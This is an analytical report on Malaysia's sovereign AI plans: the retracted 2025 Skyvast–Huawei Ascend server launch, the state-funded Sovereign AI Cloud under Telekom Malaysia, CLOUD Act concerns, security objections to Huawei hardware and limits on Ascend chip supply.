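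At the launch, Teo also witnessed the opening of a Malaysia-China Trusted Data Zone, a link between Cyberjaya, a technology town near Kuala Lumpur, and the Lin-gang free trade zone in Shanghai. Skyvast Data was to operate the Malaysian end and Shanghai International Data Port the Chinese end. The zone's stated purpose was cross-border AI development, but the launch coverage did not specify which data could be transferred. This complicates the promise, because anything sent to Shanghai would no longer be stored only in Malaysia and would come under Chinese law.

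The operator was Malaysian, which is a real difference from renting a US company's cloud. But the April memorandum gave Skyvast the commercial work of finding customers, advising on uses and marketing the service. In a separate memorandum with Huawei, exchanged at the same ceremony, the logistics company Tiong Nam took on designing, building and operating its own system. Skyvast may also have had engineers who could do this work, and one server would not need many. It is less clear whether Skyvast could run 375 servers with Huawei's cloud software without relying on Huawei's staff.

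The project did worst on supply, since under the memorandum the accelerators, Kunpeng servers, cloud software and network equipment would all come from Huawei. Domino Theory reasonably asked how this was more sovereign than Nvidia's $4.3 billion partnership with the Malaysian conglomerate YTL, since both use foreign hardware through a local partner. Loo, in *Unpacking Sovereign AI*, found that policymakers and startups in Malaysia understood sovereign AI as local data, local infrastructure and local talent. She treated dependence on foreign chips largely as a given. By that standard, both Skyvast's project and YTL's could qualify as sovereign.

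A better argument for Huawei was that Malaysia would have a second supplier if the United States restricted the first. When Huawei and Skyvast signed in April, the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect on 15 May. It would have limited Malaysia to the equivalent of 49,901 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2027, according to Domino Theory, with some flexibility for small orders. Skyvast's 3,000 chips would have added only about 6% to that allowance, even if each had matched an H100. That was too little to replace US supply, though it might have given Malaysian engineers experience with an alternative and the government something to bargain with. By the time Teo spoke, Washington had announced that it was dropping the rule.

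DeepSeek's model created less dependence than the hardware did. The company cannot withdraw a copy that Skyvast has already downloaded, and Malaysian developers can retrain it on local material. They would still start from DeepSeek's choices about training data and politically sensitive subjects, and would rely on the company for new versions. The model also runs on Nvidia chips, so using it did not require Ascend chips.

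The project was meant to free Malaysia from foreign laws. Its Malaysian operator offered some protection from the CLOUD Act, but Huawei's chips added none. The US government said the chips were subject to American law, and using them carried the export-control risk that BIS had just announced.

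## The withdrawal: who took back what, and why

Malaysia backed away from the project in two corrections that do not match. On 20 May 2025 the office of Teo Nie Ching, the deputy communications minister, withdrew her remarks about Huawei but did not call the project private. A day later the trade ministry, MITI, said the project was private and not the government's, but still described it as involving Huawei.

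### 19 to 22 May

The Vibes had reported the launch by 12:39 p.m. on Monday 19 May. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, soon wrote on X that "the full Chinese stack is here". He added that the administration had rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule "just in time", according to Keegan's *Huawei was slated to deliver the “full Chinese stack”*. Keegan explains that a stack consists of the layers of an AI system: the data centre, the servers, the chips, and the model and software that run on them. Sacks was exaggerating, since a Malaysian company ran the system in Malaysia.

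Sacks was also arguing in Washington that countries building data centres would turn to Chinese suppliers unless American hardware reached them first. The week before, the administration had announced deals to send tens of thousands of advanced US chips, and probably more than a million, to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The deals divided officials and drew criticism from both parties in Congress, according to a Bloomberg report in Free Malaysia Today. Sacks did not ask Malaysia to do anything, and the country only partly fitted his argument. Skyvast had signed with Huawei before Washington dropped the Diffusion Rule, but Teo launched the project afterwards.

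On 20 May Bloomberg asked Teo's office for comment, and the office replied that it was retracting her remarks on Huawei. It gave no reason and did not name another maker of the server's chips.

Some of the launch coverage changed too. Bernama had apparently removed Huawei's name from its report by 7:27 that evening, when Chee last updated an article based on it. The Vibes cut its sentence about Ascend servers at some point but still lists Huawei among the partners Teo thanked. Neither outlet explained its edits, so it is unclear whether the government requested them. If it did, the effect was brief, because on 21 May Bernama reported both the original remarks and the retraction in an article The Star published as *Malaysian govt not involved in Skyvast-Huawei AI initiatives, Miti clarifies*.

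Huawei had not yet commented when Bloomberg first reported the retraction. By Wednesday 21 May, a representative had told Bloomberg that the company had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the government had bought none, according to the updated report in the Taipei Times. MITI issued its statement the same day. The prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, also said that Malaysia remained "fiercely independent" between the United States and China, Domino Theory reported. Neither ministry is known to have reconciled the two corrections after 21 May.

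| Claim at the launch | Government response by 21 May |
|---|---|
| The servers use Huawei's Ascend chips | Teo's office withdrew it on 20 May and named no other supplier |
| The project is a national one | MITI denied it on 21 May |
| Skyvast and Leadyo will install 3,000 accelerators by 2026 | Teo's office withdrew the link to Huawei; neither ministry addressed the plan itself |
| The Prime Minister's Office and the communications ministry are early users | Neither ministry addressed it |
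| The system runs a DeepSeek model | Neither ministry addressed it |

### What MITI conceded and what it left open

MITI's four-paragraph statement, *AI-Powered Government Infrastructure Must Go Through Appropriate Due Diligence* (2025), does not mention Teo, the United States, Ascend or chips.

In the first paragraph, MITI describes a "privately driven" initiative "involving Skyvast Corporation and Huawei Technologies", so it accepts that the project exists and that Huawei has some part in it. It denies that the government "developed, endorsed, or coordinated" the project, or that the project belongs to any government-to-government agreement or "nationally mandated technology programme".

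Most of MITI's statement is believable, since the partners in the known agreements were companies and nobody had reported any public funding. The claim that the government had not endorsed the project is much harder to accept. A deputy minister had launched the system, called it a "policy breakthrough" and linked it to her ministry's "core mandate". As Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia’s MITI says govt not involved in AI project* pointed out, the digital ministry had also publicised the memorandum between Huawei and Skyvast in April, in a press release that mentioned Ascend chips. MITI may have meant that the cabinet had never formally approved the project, but it did not say so. It also did not deny that government offices were using the system, which a ministry could do by renting computing from a private company, without endorsing or coordinating the project.

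In the second paragraph, MITI said the government was keen to build AI infrastructure for the public sector, but any such project would have to pass "legal, operational, and reputational processes and due diligence". This implies that Skyvast's project had not been through them. MITI did not exclude Huawei from a later project that had been through these checks, and it did not say who would carry them out or what would count as passing. The government could therefore consider Huawei's chips again in 2026 without contradicting its trade ministry.

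The third paragraph contains the promise that mattered most in Washington. MITI said Malaysia was committed to "full compliance with all applicable export control laws" and to "emerging guidance from global regulatory authorities". The second phrase seems to refer to the US notice of 13 May, issued eight days earlier. But MITI did not say that US law was "applicable" to a Malaysian company using a Chinese chip, which is the point in dispute. It also qualified the commitment by giving special weight to rules based on "the principles of multilateralism" with the World Trade Organization at their core. The US guidance is one country's interpretation of its own law, so Malaysia could later argue that it had never promised to follow it.

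Two news reports made the promise sound firmer than it was by leaving out the qualification. Developing Telecoms ended its quotation just before it, and Bloomberg, in September 2026, quoted only the part of the sentence that committed to export control laws.

The last paragraph reaffirms Malaysia's "sovereign right to formulate its policies in line with national interests". This doesn't commit the government to anything, but coming right after a promise to comply, it signalled to Washington that Malaysia had not accepted a US veto and gave Beijing some assurance that MITI was not rejecting Chinese technology as such.

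### Huawei's denial and the eight accelerators

Huawei's denial was also narrow. Bloomberg paraphrased it as a denial of sales "in Malaysia", and Keegan then reported it as a denial of sales "to Malaysia", which would cover more. Without the representative's exact words, either preposition is weak evidence of what Huawei denied. Both versions concern past sales, so neither rules out a later sale of 3,000 chips. Nor does either conflict with the April memorandum, in which Huawei and Skyvast agreed to promote a service together. Huawei also said the government had bought no chips, which could be true even if government offices used chips that belonged to someone else.

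The harder problem is the single server. The communications ministry had said that it contained eight Ascend accelerators, according to Developing Telecoms. There are at least five ways to fit that together with Huawei's denial:

- Leadyo, Skyvast's Chinese partner, or another company bought the chips in China and shipped them to Malaysia, so that the sale took place elsewhere.
- A distributor sold them. Huawei would then have made no sale in Malaysia itself, although its chips had reached a Malaysian customer.
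- Huawei or Leadyo lent the server for a trial or for the launch, and nobody in Malaysia paid for it.
- The chips were not Ascends. The ministry may have assumed that they were because the April memorandum specified them, in which case Teo's office was correcting a mistake.
- Huawei's representative was wrong, or was not telling the truth.

The fourth explanation, that Teo's office got the supplier wrong, would make the retraction an ordinary correction. The office never named the right supplier, which counts slightly against this explanation, though an office under pressure from reporters may not have known the answer. No public information narrows the list of explanations further.

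Skyvast would face much the same legal risk under any of the first three explanations, because the US prohibition covers using a borrowed chip as well as buying one.

### Three accounts of the retreat

US pressure is the most obvious explanation. Teo's office withdrew the claim about Huawei within a day, after a White House adviser had drawn attention to it and a week after the US warning. It withdrew only that claim, and Huawei was what Washington objected to. Malaysia also had a lot to lose at the time. Talks with the United States on tariffs and chip exports had begun on 6 May, and a Malaysian delegation was in Washington the following week to continue them, according to Domino Theory. MITI's promise about export controls also suggests US pressure, since a ministry that wanted only to correct a mistake about ownership would not have needed to mention them.

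In September 2026 Bloomberg reported, in an article reprinted by Deccan Chronicle, that the United States had "privately lambasted" Malaysia over the affair. This is the best evidence that American officials complained directly, but the article does not say who complained, to whom or when. The timing matters because a complaint on the morning of 20 May could have caused the retraction, while one on 22 May would have come too late, though it might explain why Malaysian officials said so little afterwards.

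The reports also leave some doubt about when Sacks posted. Developing Telecoms, citing Bloomberg, reported that the retraction came shortly after the post. The versions of the Bloomberg report in Free Malaysia Today and the Taipei Times mention the post first but do not say when Sacks wrote it. They say that Teo's office announced the retraction when Bloomberg contacted it. A reporter's questions about US export rules could have alarmed the office without any call from Washington.

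MITI said people had mistaken a private project for a national one. This is largely true of the project's ownership and funding, but it does not explain why Teo's office withdrew the mention of Huawei and kept the word "national". To correct that mistake, her office should have withdrawn "national" and could have left Huawei in.

The project also had closer ties to the state than "privately driven" suggests. In November 2024 the communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, attended the signing of a joint venture between Skyvast and Sirage Capital to build the technology park in Perlis. MIDA's *Bandar Teknologi Maju Perlis to offer over 2000 jobs in technology fields* reports that he promoted the park's training for young people at a press conference that day. MIDA's *Bandar Teknologi Maju Perlis set to drive digital economy growth* (2025) reports that by January 2025 a Perlis state body, chaired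 by the state secretary, was working with the venture on the 600-acre site. MIDA, the trade ministry's investment agency, had thus been publicising Skyvast's plans. These ties don't make the AI server a government project, but they help explain why Teo felt able to present it as one.

Poor coordination between ministries would explain the announcement. The digital ministry publicised the memorandum in April, before the United States issued its warning about Ascend chips. The communications ministry then built a launch around the same partnership six days after the warning. MITI deals with export controls, so anyone there who checked the speech would have had good reason to remove Huawei's name. The mismatch between the two corrections also suggests that the ministries had not agreed on what to say, even after the trouble started. However, there is no direct evidence of who saw the speech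 beforehand, and officials may have read it and misjudged how Washington would react.

The most likely explanation is that Teo's ministry announced the project without properly considering the US warning, and that the government then dropped Huawei's name because it was concerned about the American reaction. Bad coordination cannot explain why the government reversed itself so fast, since ministries often contradict each other without anyone withdrawing anything. Because the project was privately owned, MITI was mostly accurate in disowning it. It is not known whether an American official had complained before the retraction.

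### The deterrence claim

Some Trump administration officials went further, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources in 2026, and took Malaysia's quick retreat as evidence that the guidance on Ascend chips was an effective deterrent. This account of their view is second-hand, and officials who support a policy have an interest in finding that it works. The claim is still worth testing, because the United States has few other cases to cite.

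The guidance could have deterred a purchase only if someone intended to make one. Skyvast may have intended to, since it had a memorandum with Huawei and a plan for 3,000 accelerators, although a memorandum is not an order. The Malaysian government, which was the party that retreated, is not known to have planned any purchase in May 2025.

The guidance may not have been what changed Malaysia's mind. BIS published it on 13 May, and Teo praised Huawei's chips in public on 19 May, so either her ministry did not know about the warning or it was not worried enough to change the speech. Malaysia retreated only after the White House and Bloomberg had taken an interest. By then it also had tariffs and its supply of Nvidia chips to think about, and it might have backed down over those even if BIS had published nothing.

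Finally, deterrence requires that someone gave up the chips. Teo's office withdrew a statement about hardware, but that doesn't show that anyone removed the hardware or cancelled an order. If Skyvast quietly kept its server and continued adding to it, the United States changed only what Malaysian officials said. A cancelled order would be proof of deterrence, as would a bank or supplier that pulled out and cited the guidance, but no such case from Malaysia is public.

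The guidance may have deterred buyers in Malaysia and elsewhere without anyone knowing, because a company that drops Huawei after reading the warning has no reason to announce it. The May 2025 episode cannot show that this happened. At most, it shows that a government which wanted good terms from Washington found its public association with Huawei's chips embarrassing. Even that effect was limited, because sixteen months later Malaysia was seriously evaluating the 910C, one of the chips that BIS had named.

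### Skyvast's system after May 2025

Kamil (2025), in *MITI*, reported on 1 August that the ministry had been asked about the internal review process for using Huawei chips in AI projects. MITI replied that the project was a private venture and that companies' choices of AI technology were not subject to government control. In May, by contrast, it had stressed compliance with export rules.

The same reply described a directive, in force since 14 July, that requires a permit to export, transfer or move advanced AI chips through Malaysia. The ministry introduced it because of international concern that smugglers were routing such chips through the country. As Kamil describes it, the directive covers chips leaving or passing through the country, so it would not have stopped Skyvast from running Ascend servers in Cyberjaya.

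MITI did not say whether the system was still running, which chips it used or whether the Prime Minister's Office was still a user, and its reply is the last known official statement on the project. It is not publicly known whether Skyvast bought more accelerators, switched to another manufacturer or shut the server down. On the day of the launch, before the controversy, VSTECS announced its agreement to market Skyvast's services, so the agreement is not a sign of later progress. CRN Asia gave the end of 2026 as the deadline for 3,000 accelerators. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that Skyvast had installed even the first 500.

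The silence does not prove that the project failed, because Skyvast is a private company and had good reason not to advertise Huawei hardware after May 2025, as did any government office still using it. But 3,000 accelerators would need hundreds of servers, a large power supply and paying customers, which would be difficult to hide from the Malaysian business press. A small system that never grew much beyond its first server would better explain the silence, though nobody has confirmed that either. In September 2026, Bloomberg's report on Malaysia's renewed interest in Huawei mentioned Teo's announcement but not Skyvast.

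## The state-funded programme and its aim of keeping data under Malaysian control

A little over four months after disowning Skyvast's private project, the Malaysian government announced a publicly funded AI system of its own. By September 2026, the system had a state-linked operator, Telekom Malaysia (TM). The government wanted it mainly to keep sensitive data out of reach of foreign law.

### Two billion ringgit and no public timetable

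In September 2025 the communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, was still studying whether Malaysia needed a sovereign cloud policy, according to The Sun's *Malaysia studies sovereign cloud policy to protect national data security*. On 2 October, at a meeting of the government's digital economy council, Anwar announced a Sovereign AI Cloud to support government services, according to Bernama's *Govt To Establish Sovereign AI Cloud To Strengthen National AI Capabilities* (2025). He allocated it 2 billion ringgit in the budget eight days later.

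The budget speech covers the cloud in one sentence, in the English text from Malaysia's Ministry of Finance. MCMC, the communications regulator, would establish it with an "investment" of that amount. Anwar did not name an operator or a chip supplier in that passage, and set no completion date. The closest he came to a deadline was his general goal of making Malaysia an "AI Nation" by 2030. The Vibes' *MCMC to expedite sovereign AI cloud rollout to bolster data security* (2025) appeared two days after the speech, but no public schedule is known.

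The digital ministry was more cautious about the project's status and slightly clearer about its purpose. Its press release, *Allocations In Belanjawan Madani 2026 Set To Spur Malaysia's Digital Transformation* (2025), calls the cloud a "proposal" that would protect national data and support "large-scale AI applications". These aims are separate because protecting data depends mostly on who runs the system, while large-scale AI depends on how many accelerators it has and how well they work together.

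MCMC holds the money, but it is unclear which part of the budget the money comes from. A summary from Malaysia's Ministry of Finance separates 81 billion ringgit of development spending from 10.8 billion ringgit of investments by federal statutory bodies and companies owned by the finance ministry. MCMC is a statutory body, so the second category seems more likely. The budget passage also does not specify how many years the 2 billion ringgit is meant to cover.

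The same speech included another MCMC project of the same size, an undersea cable called SALAM between peninsular Malaysia and the states of Sabah and Sarawak. Tanner reports in *TM Tech accepts offer to build Malaysia's SALAM subsea cable* that a TM subsidiary has since accepted MCMC's approval to provide the cable. News that TM has won a 2 billion ringgit project from MCMC could therefore be about either project.

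The programme in Bloomberg's September 2026 report is almost certainly the Sovereign AI Cloud, since the amount and purpose match. At $494 million, it was about three times the size of Skyvast's planned $160 million project. If accelerators cost the $20,000 each implied by Skyvast's budget, the whole sum would buy about 25,000 of them, but the real number would have to be much lower because the money must also pay for buildings, networks, electricity and staff. Bloomberg's sources said it was unclear how many chips Malaysia would buy.

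### How Telekom Malaysia became the operator

TM was an obvious candidate because it already sold cloud services to ministries. It was the only Malaysian company on the government's panel of cloud providers, according to Telekom Malaysia's *TM One Cloud Alpha ready to accelerate public sector digital transformation* (2022). The panel's other members were Amazon, Microsoft and Google. In a July 2026 presentation to civil servants, Telekom Malaysia (2026) offered to connect its cloud to the government's internal network, so that agencies could use the cloud as if it were one of their own data centres.

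Bloomberg's sources said the government selected TM after a public tender. Bloomberg is the only known source for this. No terms of the tender are publicly known, so it is unclear who else bid, whether foreign companies could lead a bid, and whether bidders had to specify the chips they would use.

The missing terms matter because, according to the same sources, some US officials were frustrated that American companies had not had enough opportunity to compete. That complaint could be valid even if the tender was open. If the government was looking for an operator, Nvidia and AMD, the two largest US makers of AI chips, had little to bid for, since they normally sell to whichever company wins. A US cloud company could have bid to run the system, but choosing one would have defeated the aim of keeping data under Malaysian control. The government later discussed another tender in which chipmakers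 could compete more directly, which suggests that the first had not settled the choice of hardware.

TM had worked with both Huawei and Nvidia, in different parts of its business. Its main cloud platform, Cloud Alpha Edge, grew out of a partnership with TM that Huawei Cloud (2020) announced for cloud services, cybersecurity and AI infrastructure. Malaysia SME says the two companies developed the platform together. TM's 2026 presentation describes it as "Designed, Built, and Operated by TM" and based on OpenStack, free software for running a cloud.

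The presentation's list of services suggests that Huawei contributed heavily to the platform. It includes three services with the names of Huawei Cloud products: ModelArts, for building and running AI models; DataArts Studio, for managing data; and FunctionGraph, for running small programs on demand. TM also planned to add Huawei's database, GaussDB, from 2026. TM may well operate the platform itself, but it probably relies on Huawei for updates to much of the software.

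TM chose Nvidia for AI computing. In December 2024 it launched a service that rents out Nvidia accelerators in its own Malaysian data centres (Telekom Malaysia, *TM Announces Sovereign GPU-as-a-Service to Empower Malaysia's AI Aspirations*, 2024). By August 2025 its cloud subsidiary, Credence, was selling this service alongside Cloud Alpha Edge. Telekom Malaysia (2025) called both sovereign, so TM evidently thought a system could use American chips and still be called sovereign.

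Either supplier would therefore have made commercial sense. Huawei designed ModelArts, which TM already offers, to work with Ascend chips, so TM could use them with its existing software. Adding more Nvidia chips would expand a service that TM's engineers already run, and customers could keep using programs written for CUDA.

### One withdrawn Huawei plan, and several other partners

Malaysia is not publicly known to have announced and then withdrawn any other Huawei AI plan from June 2025 to August 2026. Bloomberg mentions only the May 2025 announcement as a precedent. The public record thus shows one withdrawn plan, followed by a new evaluation under a different programme.

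Huawei stayed active in Malaysia during those months through a training programme and a July 2026 memorandum with the National Cyber Security Agency, but neither was an agreement to supply accelerators for the sovereign cloud.

The government also sought agreements with Huawei's competitors. On 9 July 2026 the cybersecurity agency and MCMC signed a memorandum with the US company IBM to explore a national centre for AI and quantum computing, according to IBM (2026). Anwar witnessed that signing too. The memorandum lists "technology neutrality" among its principles, which here means not favouring one country's or company's products. IBM's centre would be for research and training, so the deal does not show that Malaysia preferred American hardware for the cloud. Huawei's memorandum is also poor evidence of a preference for Chinese hardware, because the same agency signed with both companies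 in one month.

A third group focused more directly on the cloud. Zchwantech, a Malaysian technology company, agreed to develop a "Sovereign AI Cloud framework" with Magna AI, which the Japanese security firm Trend Micro and the Taiwanese manufacturer Wistron had set up together. Focus Malaysia's *Zchwantech Group partners Magna AI to support Malaysia’s Sovereign AI Cloud* reports that Fahmi witnessed the signing. A minister's presence does not guarantee a government contract, as Skyvast had found.

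### Anwar's objection to the CLOUD Act

In public, Anwar argued for the cloud mainly by citing the CLOUD Act. He had cited it in the budget speech, and in April 2026 he told university students, "I do not consider that law reasonable", then asked how one argues with President Trump. He probably said this in his 28 April speech at UCSI University in Kuala Lumpur. In that speech he also said the sovereign cloud was not meant to restrict investment by global technology companies, according to Bernama's *Foreign Tech Companies Must Provide Training For Local Talent*. He wanted US companies to keep building data centres in Malaysia while the government kept its most sensitive data out of them.

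He was more specific in July, when he claimed that US companies may "penetrate and get all the data" in any country they invest in, according to Bernama's *Malaysia Needs Sovereign Cloud To Safeguard Critical Security And Personal Data* (2026). He said Malaysia could not change that, so it needed a sovereign cloud for "critical security and personal data". He added that there would be firewalls, but that there were limits to the protection an open country could expect.

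This overstates the law. The CLOUD Act obliges certain companies to hand over particular data when US authorities make a valid legal demand, but it gives companies no right to take their customers' data. A firewall would not help against such a demand, because it keeps out intruders, and a company complying with a court order already has access.

The CLOUD Act arose from a dispute over emails that Microsoft kept in Ireland. US prosecutors obtained a warrant for them in 2013, and Microsoft refused to hand them over. An appeals court sided with the company in 2016. In 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court, Congress passed the Act to establish that the location of the data made no difference. Daskal (2026), in *Unpacking and Updating the CLOUD Act*, says the Act clarified what US law enforcement could already demand, and considers it widely misread.

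The Act binds providers of an "electronic communication service", which lets users send and receive messages, or a "remote computing service", which offers the public computer storage or processing. A cloud company provides the second and often the first as well. The Act does not limit these terms to American companies, so it can also bind a foreign provider that does enough business in the United States for a US court to have jurisdiction over it.

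A provider must produce data in its "possession, custody, or control". Roughly, a company possesses data that it holds itself, has custody of data that it looks after for someone else, and controls data that another party holds but that it can obtain. Some US courts require the company to have a legal right to obtain the data, while others require only that it could do so in practice. Under either test, a US parent company will usually control the data that its wholly owned Malaysian subsidiary stores.

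Prosecutors generally need a warrant to obtain the contents of messages or files, and a judge must first find probable cause that the material contains evidence of a crime. A provider can challenge the demand, but the Act's special procedure for conflicts with foreign law is available only for countries that have a data-sharing agreement with the United States under the Act, and Malaysia is not known to have one. US investigators have looked closely at Malaysian public affairs before, notably the theft of billions of dollars from the state fund 1MDB, so Anwar's concern is plausible.

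### Who would hold the data: three cases

If Microsoft ran the sovereign cloud from its data centres in Malaysia, it would hold the government's files, and a US warrant could require it to hand them over because it is under US jurisdiction. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that French public data would never go to US authorities without France's agreement. A Microsoft executive in Malaysia would be equally unable to give that guarantee for Malaysian data.

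Encryption would reduce this exposure. If the Malaysian government alone held the keys, Microsoft could hand over only scrambled files. But an AI model normally needs readable text. If an official asks a model to summarise a confidential report, the system must decrypt the report, at least briefly, on machines that Microsoft operates. Holding the keys therefore protects stored files better than it protects files a model is processing.

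If TM runs the cloud on Nvidia chips, TM holds the files, grants access and keeps the logs. Nvidia has sold it equipment and has no copy of what ministries store there. If served with a US warrant, Nvidia could hand over only what it has, such as error reports that TM sent to Nvidia's support staff. If Nvidia ran the system remotely for TM, a court might find that Nvidia could obtain files in practice. TM can prevent that by running the machines itself.

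US authorities might instead try to compel Telekom Malaysia (TM). They would need a US court with jurisdiction over the company, which could depend on its US subsidiaries, customers and contracts. TM's *Cloud Alpha Edge (CAE)* promises that data on its platform is "subject solely to Malaysian law". That is too confident for a company with international business, although a Malaysian state-linked company would be much harder to compel than Microsoft.

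In the last case, TM runs the cloud on Huawei chips. It again holds the files, and its exposure to US courts is unchanged. The small amount of information that might go back to the supplier, such as error reports, would go to a Chinese company instead of an American one. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, so the Chinese government, rather than the US government, might gain access to that information.

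The CLOUD Act is therefore a reason to prefer TM to Microsoft, but almost no reason to prefer Huawei to Nvidia. The definition in *Owning the future* (2025), by the Malaysian think tank ISIS Malaysia, is based on government control, location in Malaysia and Malaysian law, so imported chips from any country can meet it.

The Act may still have helped Huawei indirectly. It gave the government a reason to look for a Malaysian operator, and the leading candidate, TM, had built its cloud with Huawei. Choosing TM made Huawei's chips easier to consider than they would have been with Microsoft or Google as the operator. This would explain why the programme combined an argument about data law with an evaluation of Chinese hardware, even though one doesn't require the other.

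The US government also disputes the premise. On 23 November 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent a cable telling US diplomats to counter foreign concerns about the Act, according to The News International's *US CLOUD Act sparks global concerns* (2026), citing Reuters. Earlier that year, the US government's annual report on trade barriers had used the term "sovereign cloud" for the first time. Geist (2026) notes that the report added sections on Canada's sovereign cloud and Japan's subsidies for a sovereign AI cloud, and objects that it does not distinguish real security concerns from protectionism. Yet five days before Rubio's cable, the United States had offered $50 million towards Malaysia's own cloud, a project that Bangkokbiznews (2026), a Thai news outlet, describes as open to American technology companies. The US government was evidently willing to accept a sovereign cloud if US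 firms had a chance to supply it.

### The US objection to Huawei hardware

US officials had a different concern about the chips, that Huawei hardware would handle intelligence material, some of it from foreign governments. Bloomberg reported that the data to be kept in Malaysia included military and intelligence material, and Anwar had said that the cloud was for the country's critical security data.

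Malaysia is not entirely free to take risks with material from other governments, because they usually share intelligence on condition that the recipient protects it and does not pass it on without permission. Malaysia belongs to the Five Power Defence Arrangements with Britain, Australia, New Zealand and Singapore, so some of what it receives may come from close intelligence partners of the United States. Those governments can share less with Malaysia without proving that Huawei would spy on it. The US ambassador to Germany warned of reduced intelligence sharing in 2019, when Berlin was considering Huawei equipment for its 5G network.

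The State Department warned about "untrusted suppliers" because, in general, authoritarian governments can manipulate, disrupt or control them. Its spokesperson gave no example of Huawei's AI chips leaking data, and no public case is known. The objection concerns what the supplier could do, which depends on how TM would run the machines.

**Updates** give a supplier the most regular access. An accelerator needs firmware (low-level software built into the device), drivers and libraries such as CANN. TM would have to install new versions to fix faults and run new models, and it could not easily inspect everything in them. A malicious update could copy data or weaken the system's defences. Getting the data out would still require an outside connection, and TM says it can offer "air-gapped" systems, which are cut off from other networks. An air gap would make theft much harder, but someone would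 still have to bring updates in, and a bad one could corrupt results or stop the machines without sending anything out.

Britain's experience shows how hard inspection can be. It set up a centre, paid for by Huawei and overseen by British officials, to examine the company's network equipment. In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported serious defects in Huawei's software engineering, which British officials attributed to poor practice, not interference by the Chinese state. The inspectors also had difficulty confirming that the code they had examined was the code running on British networks. Ascend servers are different equipment, but Malaysia would face the same problem with every update, and it has no publicly known inspection centre of that kind.

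**Maintenance and support** can expose data. An engineer who logs in remotely to repair a fault may be able to see files or change settings. Error reports can contain fragments of the data being processed, and a broken storage drive may still hold data when it leaves the building. TM can control most of this by supervising visits, refusing remote connections, checking reports before it sends them and destroying old drives. It would need enough engineers who understand the system to manage without the supplier's help, which is harder when the hardware is new to them.

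TM's presentation also includes a privacy service that encrypts or masks classified data so that a vendor's administrators can manage the infrastructure without reading the data. This works well for databases and stored files. Like customer-held keys, it protects AI workloads less completely, because a model summarising an intelligence report needs the text, and the accelerator's memory holds the data the model is working on. Masking names beforehand would protect some of the data but could make the answer useless.

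Huawei could also do harm by withdrawing updates or spare parts, either by its own choice or on Beijing's orders. The machines would keep working at first but become less secure and less useful over time.

Nvidia could do most of these things too, because it also supplies firmware and drivers and the US government could put pressure on it. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in one of its chips, and the company denied that its chips had back doors. For its own secrets, Malaysia is partly choosing between trusting Washington and trusting Beijing, and a government that calls itself independent of both might reasonably distrust either supplier. The case for Nvidia is much stronger for material that the United States or its partners have shared, because they distrust Huawei and accept American hardware.

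Malaysia could meet much of the objection by keeping intelligence and military material on a small isolated system with hardware that its partners accept, and using Huawei chips for less sensitive work such as translation or answering questions about public services. No public plan for the cloud describes such a division. The division would not solve the export-control problem, because the BIS guidance applies to a 910C whatever data it processes.

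## Whether Huawei could supply the chips

Huawei could probably have supplied a few thousand Ascend 910Cs to Malaysia, since it planned to make hundreds of thousands in 2026. But Chinese companies wanted more accelerators than it could produce and were paying rising prices for them. Supply to Malaysia therefore depended mostly on whether Huawei would put a foreign government ahead of customers at home.

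### What limits production

Huawei designs the Ascend chips and relies on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC to make them. Export controls keep SMIC from buying the extreme ultraviolet machines that its leading rivals use to print the finest circuits. With older machines, SMIC has to expose some layers of a chip several times to get similar detail. Each extra step takes time and can introduce a fault, which reduces the share of dies that work. Dies are the pieces of silicon that do the computing, and each 910C needs two working ones.

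Huawei also needs high-bandwidth memory. Each 910C carries eight stacks, so 600,000 chips would use 4.8 million. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the market, and in December 2024 the US government tightened its limits on sales of the memory to China. Chinese chipmakers have since turned increasingly to grey-market dealers, who typically charge several times what buyers elsewhere pay, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026).

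Huawei has not said who makes its own memory for the Ascend 950 series, or where. The shortage continued into November 2026, when the technology publication The Information reported that Chinese memory makers could not produce enough. According to a summary of that report in *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026), Huawei had asked some customers to find their own memory.

### Estimates for 2025 and 2026

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year, and that most or all would go to companies in China. Three months later, Bloomberg's sources said Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, which implies about 300,000 for 2025. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* summarises the Bloomberg report.

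The two estimates for 2025 could both be right, because Kessler was talking about production capacity, whereas Bloomberg's projections included dies Huawei already had in stock. That stock may have been large, since TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, had made many Ascend dies for a Chinese intermediary before it stopped supplying that company in 2024. Kessler also had a reason to choose a low number, because his agency runs the controls meant to hold Huawei back.

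The 2026 figure of 600,000 910Cs was a plan, and at two dies each, the chips would use 1.2 million dies. Bloomberg's sources also said that Huawei could have up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend line that year, based on the company's own estimate of how many would work. Huawei has since begun making the 950 series, so it may have moved some capacity away from the 910C.

No later figure for 910C production is public, nor is a count of deliveries. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted at its annual conference in September 2026 that supply could not keep up with demand. Huawei may still have met its target, because demand could have exceeded even a doubled output.

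The size of any order for the 2026 programme is unknown, so the table compares these estimates with the two sizes reported for Skyvast's 2025 plan.

| Order | Share of 200,000 (US ceiling for 2025) | Share of 300,000 (implied by Bloomberg for 2025) | Share of 600,000 (Huawei's plan for 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 chips | 1.5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 24,000 chips | 12% | 8% | 4% |

An order for 3,000 chips would be small on any of these estimates. An order for 24,000 would be large if production had stayed near the US figure. But Huawei may have promised its whole output to other customers, leaving no chips for an order of either size.

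### Demand inside China

DeepSeek alone planned to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), a reprint from Bloomberg. That is more than 50 times the smaller Malaysian order. Huawei is also the largest Chinese supplier to ByteDance, TikTok's developer. ByteDance was so short of computing power that a smaller chipmaker, Iluvatar CoreX, gave it processors set aside for Iluvatar's own use.

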